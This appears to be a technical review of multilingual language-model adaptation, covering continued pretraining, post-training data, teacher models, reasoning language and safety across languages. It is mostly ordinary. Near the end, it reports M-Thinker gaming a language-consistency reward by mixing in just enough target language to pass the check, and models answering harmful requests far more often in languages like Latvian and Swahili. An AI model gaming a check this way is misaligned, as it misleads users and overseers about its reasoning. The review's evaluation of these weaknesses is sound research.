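Most teams that want a better model in their own language continue pretraining an open-weight model on text in that language rather than pretrain one from scratch. Comparing the adapted model with the base model shows how much the team's whole recipe helped, even when the base model's developer keeps the original training data secret, but it seldom shows which part of the recipe was responsible.

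### How teams adapt a model

A team first chooses a base model. AI Singapore, a national programme, builds the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. The programme chose Gemma 3 27B for version 4 because the model already handled many languages and was small enough to train and run efficiently, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*.

The base model comes with a tokenizer, which the team can keep or extend. *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026), a report on a model for Tajik, describes adding tokens for the new language as a common step. AI Singapore kept Gemma 3's tokenizer, which worked well for its target languages. It also kept the original tokenizer when it built SEA-LION v4.8 on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), however, Nemotron's tokenizer needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer.

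The team then trains the model on a mixture of target-language text, English and often code. The English and code are included to limit forgetting, the loss of abilities the model already had. Each training step adjusts the parameters to predict the current text better, so training only on Thai text, for example, does not maintain the model's ability in algebra. Mixing in text like the original training data, known as replay, helps preserve such abilities. English may also improve the model's performance in the target language, according to experiments that *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) cites.

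Instruction tuning is needed after continued pretraining, even if the base model could already follow instructions. One model in SEA-LION's third version started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 77 on following instructions in Indonesian (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *SEA-LION*). The score fell to 26 after continued pretraining, then rose to 85 after instruction tuning, preference training and several merges with other models.

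### Gains and losses in Southeast Asian languages

The table gives average scores on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, and on six English tests. The first three rows compare models before instruction tuning. The last two compare finished models on a later, larger version of SEA-HELM, so their scores are not comparable with the others.

| Model and base | Tokens added | SEA-HELM before | After | English before | After |
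|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3, Llama 3.1 8B | 200 billion | 35.4 | 41.4 | 13.9 | 16.6 |
| SEA-LION v3, Gemma 2 9B | 200 billion | 41.5 | 48.7 | 21.2 | 22.4 |
| Sailor2 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 500 billion | 42.0 | 42.6 | 25.0 | 17.7 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, Nemotron 3 30B | 150 billion | 46.9 | 51.6 | Not reported | Not reported |
| SEA-LION v4.8, Nemotron 3 120B | 33.5 billion | 49.3 | 63.4 | Not reported | Not reported |

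For SEA-LION v3, Ng and colleagues tried different data mixtures in trial runs of 10 billion tokens each and chose 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% code. They credit the English share with preventing forgetting, but the English averages slightly overstate the result. Gemma's average rose only because its score for following English instructions rose from 20.4 to 30.1. Its average across the other five tests fell from 21.3 to 20.9, and its score on hard mathematics problems fell from 13.1 to 9.9. The Llama figures are less informative because the "before" score comes from the base version of Llama 3.1, while the training started from the instruction-tuned version.

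Sailor2 added the most text and gained the least on this test. In *Sailor2*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent forgetting by inserting extra layers into Qwen2.5, so that the model could learn new knowledge without overwriting the old. They also replayed 100 billion tokens, mostly English and Chinese. Its English score still fell by 7.3 points, and its score on hard mathematics dropped from 18.9 to 7.0. SEA-LION v3 also replayed about 50 billion tokens of English, but Sailor2 trained on two and a half times as much text in total, left out code, and used a maximum learning rate ten times as high. Any of these differences could explain why it forgot more.

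Sailor2's small gain in the table probably understates its benefits. Ng and colleagues, who built a competing model, measured these scores with a version of SEA-HELM that covered only Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil. Most of Sailor2's gain was in Tamil, which isn't one of its 13 languages, while its Vietnamese score fell. The test left out Burmese and Khmer, whose available text Dou and colleagues had repeated almost four times. On a broader collection of tests in 31 languages of the region, Sailor2's chat version scored 60.2 and Qwen2.5's scored 54.5.

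The newest SEA-LION models, from September 2026, gained mostly in the languages where their base models were weakest:

| Language | 30B before | 30B after | 120B before | 120B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |

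The larger model's average rose three times as much as the smaller one's, even though it was trained on less than a quarter as much added text, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. Much of the gain may come from post-training, in which both models learned from a teacher with 550 billion parameters. The scores were measured after that stage, so they don't show the effect of continued pretraining alone.

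The continued-pretraining corpus had no dedicated Filipino text, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* attributes the gain in Filipino to transfer from other languages and to general improvement. But the instruction data did include Filipino, which is a simpler explanation.

### Bulgarian, Chichewa and Māori

INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University, has adapted Gemma models to Bulgarian. According to Google DeepMind's *INSAIT creates leading Bulgarian-first LLM with Gemma 2*, the institute trained its Gemma 2 version on about 85 billion tokens of Bulgarian and 15 billion of English. The English share is smaller than SEA-LION v3's, but INSAIT also used a method it calls Branch-and-Merge to reduce forgetting. It trains copies of a model on different portions of the new text and then merges their parameters, which tends to keep what the copies have in common and dilute changes found in only one.

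In *Beyond English*, a Google blog post, Di Felice (2024) reports that the adapted models outperformed much larger Bulgarian models and kept Gemma's English and mathematical skills, but gives no scores for those skills. The case shows that a team can adapt a model using 100 billion tokens, but it is weak evidence about how well the method preserves English skills.

In March 2026, INSAIT presented BgGPT 3.0, which is based on Gemma 3 (BNR, *INSAIT has presented BgGPT 3.0*, 2026). INSAIT says the new version combines a stronger base model with changes to the training. Any difference between BgGPT 3.0 and the previous generation would therefore reflect both INSAIT's training changes and Google's improvements to the base model.

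Bulgarian has enough text for a run of this size, but many languages do not. *BYOL* (2026) describes a method for Chichewa, which is spoken in southern Africa, and Māori. The researchers used GPT-5 to rewrite the available web text in each language, and a smaller model to rewrite educational English pages. They then translated the English pages into the target language. The full mixture contains equal numbers of tokens from rewritten target-language text, rewritten English and translated English, so two-thirds of it is in the target language.

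The researchers compared four data mixtures, starting with unprocessed web text, to measure what each component adds. This is more informative than a single before-and-after comparison. The main risk is that errors in GPT-5's Chichewa enter the training data, so the team used the larger model to produce that text.

### Which languages and text to mix

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest controlled comparison of data mixtures in *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining*. They used three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, the older Llama 2 7B, and Viking 7B, which had trained mainly on Nordic languages, English and code. They trained each model separately on three groups of languages with four kinds of data, making 36 runs. The data was either ordinary text or pairs of translated sentences, with or without code. Each run used only about 100 million tokens of text, a two-thousandth of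 SEA-LION v3's total.

The table shows how often the models picked the right topic for a news headline from seven options. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The low-resource group is Zulu, Chichewa, Shona, Wolof, Khmer and Kyrgyz, and the high-resource group is Chinese and German.

| Base model and languages | Before | Ordinary text | Translated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, high-resource | 76.6% | 64.2% | 71.4% |
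| Llama 3.1, low-resource | 56.9% | 52.0% | 62.9% |
| Llama 2, high-resource | 37.8% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 2, low-resource | 17.4% | 24.5% | 20.8% |
| Viking, high-resource | 34.8% | 26.0% | 36.6% |
| Viking, low-resource | 17.6% | 21.3% | 29.3% |

Training on translated pairs raised the low-resource score for every base model, but it damaged the models' writing. When Llama 3.1 translated from high-resource languages into English, its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 28.0 to 25.5 after training on ordinary text and to 7.5 after training on translated pairs. Models trained on pairs often finished a translation and then kept going in another language. One model that was asked for Chinese added a passage in Marathi. Li and colleagues blame the format of the training data, which always put a sentence with a language label before its translation with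 another label. A developer who looked only at the topic test would have missed this problem.

In medium-resource languages, Llama 3.1 scored 65.9% on topic classification before any extra training, 52.5% after training on ordinary text alone, and 62.8% when a third of the tokens were code. Code contains no Yoruba, so it probably helped by acting as replay and limiting the drop.

Li and colleagues also tested an earlier study's claim that Chinese, Cebuano, Marathi, Zulu and Khmer are "altruistic", meaning that training on them helps other languages while barely affecting the model's skill in the languages themselves. In 10 of the 12 runs on these languages, accuracy in related languages fell, by as much as 32% of its starting value. Accuracy in the supposedly altruistic languages themselves ranged from a 24% fall to a 62% rise. These results suggest that a developer can't rely on the label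 when deciding, for example, whether to add Zulu to help Xhosa and Swati.

The base model predicted the effect on related languages better than the label did. With Llama 3.1, accuracy in related languages fell in all 12 runs, whichever group of languages the model trained on. With Llama 2, it rose in eight of 12. Llama 3.1 started with much higher accuracy in these languages, so it had more to lose, whereas Llama 2 started near chance in many of them and could hardly get worse. These runs were short and included little English, so longer runs with more replay might do less harm. Still, they give developers little reason to choose training languages by such labels.

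### Adapting a model or starting from scratch

A team with enough text and computing power could instead pretrain a model on its own language alone. To compare the two options, Longpre and colleagues trained one 2-billion-parameter model from scratch for each of eight languages and continued training another that had already been pretrained on 420 languages with UniMax sampling. They call this continued training fine-tuning, although it uses raw text.

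The pretrained multilingual model had the lower loss at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Adapting the multilingual model was therefore the better use of computing power only for training runs below that range. It is unclear why the pretrained model fell behind.

The range depends on the starting model. English made up 5% of that model's training tokens, and each of the other tested languages made up 1.4%. The main text of the ATLAS paper says the model had trained on 1 billion tokens, but the appendix says 1 trillion. The appendix figure is more plausible because the appendix also says the aim was to match real-world practice. The model would have seen about 14 billion Hindi tokens if it had trained on a trillion tokens, but only 14 million if it had trained on a billion. A starting model that had learned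 more Hindi should stay ahead for longer, so the crossover for a model like Gemma 3 could be much higher.

The crossover also rises with model size. Longpre and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach it grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.65. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the number of tokens grows with parameters to the power 0.65. Going from 2 to 8 billion parameters would multiply the tokens needed by 4^0.65, or about 2.5, which moves the range to roughly 350 to 700 billion tokens.

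Few languages have that much text. After cleaning, Dou and colleagues had 475 billion tokens of Vietnamese and 325 billion of Indonesian, but 61 billion of Thai, 6.5 billion of Burmese and 1.7 billion of Khmer. By this measure, adapting an existing model is clearly better for Thai and languages with less text. It may be better for Vietnamese too, because the comparison covers only loss in the target language, and a model trained only on Vietnamese would lack the English, mathematics and code that an adapted model can keep.

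### How much the base model contributes

Before any adaptation, Gemma 2 9B scored 41.5 on SEA-HELM. Llama 3.1 8B reached 41.4 only after training on 200 billion more tokens, so on this test choosing the better base model raised the score about as much as continued pretraining did. Gemma was six points ahead before both models were trained on the same text and seven points ahead afterwards. The gap between base models was wider in the news-topic results, where Llama 2's best low-resource score in the table above was 24.5%, less than half of what Llama 3.1 scored with no extra training.

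The base model also affects how much the added text helps. AI Singapore found that Gemma 3 had probably already seen the good public text in languages like Indonesian, and that new text improved it more. *OpenSeal* (2026) puts the added text for the Gemma version of SEA-LION v4 at about 500 billion tokens, but some of those tokens may have taught the model little. Outsiders can't tell how many, because Google has not published Gemma 3's language shares. *Specializing Without Forgetting* (2026) set aside 22 languages to test whether training on related ones helped, but for the same reason could not check whether Gemma 3 had already learned them.

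A team may not need continued pretraining if the base model is strong enough. AI Singapore built SEA-LION v4.5, released in May 2026, from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B using only distillation and merging, according to the model card, *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*. Four months later, AI Singapore returned to continued pretraining for the Nemotron models, which had scored 5 or less in Burmese.

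## Post-training in many languages

Post-training takes far less text than continued pretraining, but most of the good examples of instructions and answers are in English. Developers need to make examples in each language unless a model that learns to follow instructions in English also follows them in other languages, such as Swahili.

### Does English training carry over?

Early experiments suggested that a small amount of text in other languages helps a lot. *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used machine translations of Alpaca, an English set of instructions and answers, to compare one model tuned on all the languages with separate models tuned on one language each. For the same amount of computation, the multilingual model did as well or better. *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (Shaham, Herzig and colleagues,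 2024) found that adding only 40 multilingual examples to an English tuning set substantially improved instruction following, even in languages that had no examples. Dang and colleagues at Cohere reported in the same year that preference training also transfers between languages. Cohere's Aya Expanse models then combined multilingual preference training with answers from several teacher models and model merging, a recipe that Tiny Aya partly repeats.

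Later experiments showed that the answer depends on the task and the size of the model. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters on 10,000 English examples, plus up to 5,000 each in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. In the smaller model, the extra examples raised performance outside English, relative to English, by 6.8% for following instructions, 8.7% for summarising and 22.7% for mathematics. Instruction following and summarising stopped improving after about 400 examples per language, while mathematics needed about 13 times as many. The larger model did almost as well with English examples alone.

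The researchers also tested Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which were missing from the fine-tuning data. Scores in these languages were usually lower than in the four training languages (Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese), and the gap stayed about the same as the training data grew. Shimabucoro and colleagues see this as a possible limit on transfer, but the gap already existed when all the examples were in English, so leaving the three languages out can't have caused it. Because the gap stayed constant, examples in the four training languages helped the three missing languages about as much as they helped the four. In mathematics, part of the gap may come from the test, because the researchers used Google Translate to make the questions in the missing languages.

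Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, ran 220 fine-tuning experiments on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 base models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested mathematics and API calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formed command for another program. Each language contributed translations of the same examples. The table shows the median change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one more language joined English in the training data:

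| Language of the test | API calling | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The added language | +9.3 | +8.4 |
| A language in neither half of the data | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| English | +0.9 | +3.4 |

The improvement in English is surprising, but it may not come from the second language. The bilingual model trained on 20,000 mathematics examples, while the English-only model trained on 10,000. The second 10,000 were translations of the first, but a model can still learn from seeing a problem worded differently. Training a model on 20,000 English problems would have shown how much the extra examples mattered.

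Training a model on many other languages can partly replace training it on the tested language. In Spanish and Japanese, models trained on six or nine other languages did at least as well as a model trained on English and the tested language. In low-resource languages, models trained on nine others matched direct training in only 62.5% of cases and did worse in the rest. In a regression on all the results, including the tested language in training added 8.9 points, and going from one training language to ten added about 3.6. Only the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, clearly got worse as languages were added, and only on API calling.

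English post-training examples are a reasonable substitute for examples in the target language when the model is large and the language has plenty of data. Small models and low-resource languages do better with examples in the target language, which developers usually have to create.

### How the Tiny Aya team made its examples

Salamanca and colleagues translated existing datasets into the languages that lacked data. They tested two translation systems on a sample in every language: Cohere's own and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model. They scored the results with programs that estimate translation quality without a human reference, and used the better system for each language. They translated the whole example if it already had a good answer in English, and only the prompt otherwise. They wrapped each prompt in tags so that the system would translate instructions instead of following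 them.

To counter translationese, the team had a model rewrite some of the conversational prompts to remove awkward phrasing, add local references or make the task harder.

Three teacher models answered the prompts: Google's Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Cohere's Command A. Command A then combined the three answers into one, a step the team calls fusion. If one teacher writes better Yoruba and another gets more facts right, the fused answer can draw on both. The team also added 312,000 translated documents in 98 languages, more than the 70 that Tiny Aya officially covers.

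They used this data to fine-tune four versions of the model, all with some English and code:

| Version | Regions in its fine-tuning data |
|---|---|
| Global | All |
| Earth | Africa, West Asia, Europe |
| Water | Asia-Pacific, West Asia, Europe |
| Fire | South Asia |

Each run took less than a day on 16 graphics processors. The Global version also went through preference training, which taught it its name, its list of languages and safe behaviour. The team kept this round short so that the model would not forget what it had already learned.

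Regional training can weaken general instruction following and safety, so the team merged each regional version with the Global one. The simplest way to merge two models is to average their parameters:

θ_merged = (1 − α) · θ_global + α · θ_region

If a parameter is 0.20 in the Global model and 0.30 in the regional one, an α of 0.4 gives 0.24 in the merged model. The team tried this method and two more complicated ones at several strengths, then used a set of development tests to pick the best merged model for each region.

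### What the regional versions gained

Salamanca and colleagues compared each merged regional model with the Global model on translation from English. The regional models did better in every region, by an average of 1.7 ChrF points in Africa and 5.5 in South Asia. The benefit was less consistent on other tasks. The Fire and Water models were much worse than the Global model in African languages, which their regional data left out.

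The gain in South Asia may be larger because Fire's regional data covers only nine languages apart from English. Earth's data covers ten African languages and the many languages of Europe and West Asia, so each African language gets a smaller share. The team used parts of Flores, the translation test behind these figures, during development. If this influenced their choice of merged models, the reported gains are slightly too high.

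This comparison covers regional fine-tuning and merging together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to translation. The main text of the Tiny Aya report has no comparison that isolates the effect of translated data, prompt rewriting, fusion or preference training. The team cites an earlier Cohere paper by Khairi and colleagues (2025) as evidence that fusion gives consistently better answers, but this doesn't show how much fusion improved Tiny Aya.

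The team also explored data mixtures on European languages first, then checked its choices on languages from other regions. A mixture developed directly on African languages might have been different.

### What rewriting the prompts does

Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Asking*, ran the missing ablation for prompt rewriting, on a different model. They translated up to 10,000 real user prompts into each of 12 European languages and had Gemma 3 27B rewrite them. In one German example, the rewriting first replaced "Thanksgiving" with the German harvest festival, Erntedankfest. A second rewrite for local content changed the subject to Christmas in Germany. Gemma also answered all the prompts, and the team fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model on each version of the data:

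| Prompts in the training data | Global MMLU | INCLUDE | Mathematics | Creative writing, wins against translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 52.5% | 47.0% | 56.2% | n/a |
| Natural phrasing | 53.1% | 46.9% | 56.5% | 63.8% |
| Natural phrasing, local content | 57.9% | 50.8% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Natural phrasing, harder tasks | 54.5% | 51.2% | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Half local content, half harder tasks | 57.2% | 51.8% | 67.3% | 66.9% |

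Fixing the prompts' phrasing hardly changed scores on tests with definite right answers, but GPT-4.1, as judge, preferred the resulting writing. Changing what the prompts asked for helped much more.

Some of this gain may come from more text. Gemma's answers to the harder prompts averaged 5,322 characters, compared with 2,451 for translated prompts, so the model also trained on about twice as much text in each language. Length can't explain the effect of local content, because those answers were slightly shorter than the answers to translated prompts. Oddly, local references raised mathematics scores by almost ten points. Mora and colleagues don't explain this increase, which may be partly due to chance differences between training runs.

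Rewriting was less reliable in the languages with the least text. In Basque and Welsh, rewriting for natural phrasing led to lower mathematics scores than plain translation, though the other rewrites led to higher ones. Human raters preferred the combined model's writing to the translation-only model's, but the team could recruit raters for only two high-resource languages. The experiment therefore supports this step of Tiny Aya's pipeline for European languages but provides little evidence about Wolof or Khmer.

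According to Mora and colleagues, the Apertus and EuroLLM teams dealt with unnatural data by filtering out poor examples after generating them, instead of rewriting the prompts beforehand. Apertus's examples cover 149 languages, while 60% of EuroLLM-22B's are in English.

### Choosing a teacher

Developers often choose the largest available model as a teacher. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, tested whether this is sensible. They had ten models each produce about 10,500 prompts and answers in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each set, then combined measures of the data's quality with the student's test results into one score, where higher is better:

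| Teacher | Average of six languages | Arabic | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.71 | −0.06 | 1.15 | 0.32 |
| Command A | 0.55 | −1.36 | 1.06 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.47 | −0.49 | −0.11 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | −0.96 | 0.18 | −0.37 |

Llama 3.1 70B did worse than a Gemma model with about a seventeenth as many parameters. The ranking also changed with the language. Command A was the best of the ten teachers in Japanese and the second worst in Arabic. This is a good reason to use several teachers, as the Tiny Aya team did. It is also a weakness in their method, since Command A wrote the final fused answers in every language.

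No method of obtaining the examples was consistently best either. With Gemma 3 27B as the teacher, answering existing prompts worked best in Arabic but was by far the worst in Indonesian, where translating English prompts and inventing new ones both did well. Miranda and colleagues suggest that developers who can't test teachers choose one from the same family as the student, which usually shares its tokenizer. This worked for Gemma, Qwen and OLMo students but not for Llama, whose models were weak teachers in general. The six languages all have plenty of text, but each of the recommendations also improved results when the researchers applied them to Tagalog.

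Students in this experiment learned from finished answers. Google and Alibaba also used distillation that gives the student more information. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and learns to match the probabilities the teacher would have assigned at each step. In off-policy distillation, it learns from text it didn't write. According to Salamanca and colleagues, Alibaba used both to post-train Qwen3-4B from larger Qwen models, and Google combined distillation from a larger instruction-tuned model with reinforcement learning for Gemma 3. As in Gemma 3's pretraining, how well the student handles Thai depends on how well its teacher does. The tests in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* don't show how much distillation contributed outside English.

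### TranslateGemma

Google's translation team trained the finished Gemma 3 models further to translate. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) compares each model before and after this training.

The team first fine-tuned the models on translated text. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's larger models, to produce 128 translations of each source text and kept the best according to MetricX, a program that estimates translation errors. For smaller languages it used human translations from two collections, one covering 123 languages and the other 170. General instruction data made up 30% of the training mixture, so that the models could still do other tasks. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward translations that scored well on MetricX and four other measures.

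MetricX scores run from 0 to 25, and lower is better. Over 55 language pairs, the average for the 12-billion-parameter model fell from 4.86 to 3.60, a drop of about a quarter. The 27-billion-parameter model improved from 4.04 to 3.09, with these changes in individual languages:

| Translation from English | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.63 | 1.19 | 27% |
| Swahili | 5.92 | 4.45 | 25% |
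| Estonian | 6.40 | 4.61 | 28% |
| Icelandic | 8.31 | 5.69 | 32% |

The same training cut errors by about the same proportion in every language, so the relative gap remained. Icelandic's error score was 5.1 times German's before training and 4.8 times afterwards.

MetricX probably exaggerates the gains, because the team used it both to select the training data and to reward the models. COMET, which it did not use as a reward, also improved, from 81.6 to 83.5 for the 12-billion-parameter model. The strongest check is the team's human evaluation, in which professional translators marked errors in ten language pairs. Lower scores are again better:

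| Language pair | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| English to Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

The human ratings confirm that the 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma improved on Gemma 3 in seven of the ten language pairs, including those with Marathi and Swahili. It was about level with Gemma 3 when translating into German and worse from Japanese into English, mainly because it mistranslated names. The 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma also beat the ordinary 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on MetricX, but the human raters found it worse in seven of the ten pairs. The two evaluations used different texts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

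The report has no scores for fine-tuning without reinforcement learning, so the contribution of each stage is unknown. Its tests also cover only translation, of text and of words in images, and a model that translates better into Swahili will not necessarily answer questions better in that language.

### What pretraining has to supply

These gains could come from new knowledge of a language or from better use of what the model had already learned. Better use seems more likely, because fine-tuning involves far less text than pretraining. A few hundred examples can show a model how to answer questions in French, but they are too little text to teach it the language. Even the 10,000 answers per language in the *Art of Asking* experiment, at about 2,450 characters each, come to only about 7 million tokens. EuroLLM-9B's pretraining used an average of 55 billion tokens for each language other than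 English, almost 8,000 times as many.

In the same experiment, the base model's pretraining covered only five of the 12 languages, including German and Ukrainian, and left out others such as Welsh, Basque and Latvian. After fine-tuning on translated prompts, translation scores were 16.6 points lower in the languages left out of pretraining than in the supported ones. The best rewriting method raised scores by 3.3 points in the left-out languages and 2.6 in the supported ones, which narrowed the gap by less than a point. Some of the gap comes from poorer translated prompts and weaker answers in the smaller languages, and scores on the translation measure may not be fully comparable between languages.

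Translated sentence pairs may also be more useful before post-training. *Bridging Linguistic Gaps* (2026) compares fine-tuning on translation instructions made from such pairs with using the pairs in continued pretraining, with a training method that links the two languages. The second approach gave much better results. The training method matters as well as the timing, because translation instructions also did worse than the language-linking method when used in continued pretraining.

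A developer can also test what a model already knows. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) describes a test in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, without fine-tuning. If reasoning helps the same models that fine-tuning helps, the fine-tuning probably taught them the format of the task, not new knowledge of the language.

Post-training can also damage abilities a model learned in pretraining. Google's team froze TranslateGemma's token embeddings because early experiments suggested that this improved translation in languages and scripts missing from the fine-tuning data.

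### The language of reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model may reason in English and then answer a Thai user in Thai, so a user who can't read English can't check the steps.

In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that even strong models often switched to English or produced fragmented reasoning in other languages. Forcing them to use the user's language made the reasoning readable but lowered accuracy. Training on only 100 examples made models more likely to use that language, but accuracy still fell.

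One reason may be that models make better use of English reasoning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted reasoning written in Swahili or Telugu into a model's response to a question in another language. The model usually answered more accurately if they translated the reasoning into English first.

More training narrows the accuracy gap. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine small models by reinforcement learning on puzzles whose answers a program can check. Each model tried every puzzle eight times, and training made the attempts that scored above the average of the eight more likely. Wrong answers earned nothing, while correct ones earned 1 point, plus half a point for the right format and half a point for reasoning in the chosen language.

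Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct, well formatted and in Bengali, two are correct and well formatted but in English, and four are wrong. With a reward for Bengali reasoning, each attempt in these groups scores 2, 1.5 and 0 respectively, and the average is 0.875. Training reinforces all four correct attempts, but the Bengali ones most. If no correct attempt is in Bengali, the language reward has no effect.

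Models rewarded for reasoning in the language of the prompt did so in 94.9% of attempts. Models rewarded for reasoning in English were still more accurate, by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points depending on the model. The gap was small in French, Chinese, Japanese and German and much larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. This loss in accuracy is smaller than the double-digit drops that Dobler and colleagues cite from Qi and colleagues, probably because the models practised reasoning in each language for longer.

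The average leaves out many difficult cases because the researchers used the native-language reward only when the model already reasoned in that language at least 2.5% of the time before they trained it. The base versions of Qwen3 met this threshold in every language tested, but most of the post-trained versions met it only in Chinese. Since the base and post-trained versions share their pretraining, Alibaba's post-training must have suppressed most reasoning in other languages.

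Rewarding a model for staying in the user's language can also backfire. *Think Natively* (2025) introduces M-Thinker, trained with a strict reward of this kind and another for reasoning that agrees with an English version. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that M-Thinker often mixed Chinese and English into reasoning that was supposed to be in another language, such as Thai, with just enough of that language to pass the automated check. A high rate of language consistency can therefore overstate how much of the reasoning a user could read.

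*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) takes the opposite approach and samples reasoning in several languages during training, so that the model can learn from whichever works. This raised average accuracy on multilingual school mathematics by 6.6 points over one reinforcement learning method and by 1.3 over a stronger one. The paper also reports large gains in language consistency, with little loss of accuracy, for Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral.

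Dobler and colleagues also measured how well reinforcement learning in one language carried over to others. The table shows the average gain over the starting models, in percentage points, with English reasoning throughout:

| Tested language | Practised tasks, English prompts | Practised tasks, prompts in the tested language | New tasks, English prompts | New tasks, prompts in the tested language |
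|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

Training in Swahili raised scores almost 15 points more than training in English on tasks the models had practised, but only 1.5 points more on new tasks. Much of the gain from Swahili prompts was therefore probably familiarity with the wording of particular puzzles, and the general skill carried over from English almost as well. Each figure is an average of nine models, but the team trained each version only once, so small differences may be noise.

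Training without English carried a different risk. On hard mathematics problems, the post-trained Qwen3-4B fell by an average of 15.7 points to 22.1% in the language it had trained on, while the base version rose by 14.1 points to 17.5%. In the post-trained Qwen3 models, training only on Swahili or Telugu also caused severe losses on new tasks with English content. Scores in Swahili and Telugu held up, so a developer who tested only the target language would have missed these losses. Training on English prompts avoided most of the loss in hard mathematics, and mixing all 11 languages was less effective. The researchers suggest that a penalty for moving too far from the starting model might also have helped, though it could limit the gains.

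## Safe behaviour across languages

A model can refuse a harmful request in English but answer a similar one in another language. Models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly during post-training, where most examples are in English. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested models on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests in English, 2.3% in Polish and 34.6% in Latvian. The team generated the requests separately in each language, so some sets may be harder than others, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. *MPO* (2025) also found that three open-weight models were less safe in lower-resource languages.

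Safety research also concentrates on English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* and found that English-only studies outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. They recommend reporting a model's safety in its worst language as well as on average.

### Unsafe or unusable

Salamanca and colleagues followed this advice when they tested Tiny Aya on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a safe answer. The last column is an average of the nine languages other than Swahili:

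| Model | Worst language | Average | Average without Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 87.0 | 91.1 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.9 | 88.7 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.7 | 88.6 | 92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.6 | 85.8 | 95 |

Tiny Aya's advantage comes almost entirely from Swahili, the worst language for each of the other three models. In each of the other nine languages, Qwen3-4B was safer than Tiny Aya by 1 to 8 points.

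Qwen3-4B's 1.6% looks alarming, but it doesn't mean that the model gave harmful answers to the other 98% of Swahili requests. The test also has a category for invalid answers, which are neither safe nor harmful:

| Answers in Swahili | Safe | Invalid | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 19% | 44% | 37% |
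| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 91% | 7% |

In Swahili, Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers about as rarely as Tiny Aya, apparently because it could hardly answer in the language. Its successor, Qwen3.5-4B, gave far more usable answers but also four times as many harmful ones. A model's Swahili can therefore improve faster than its safety in Swahili, and users may be most at risk before its safety catches up.

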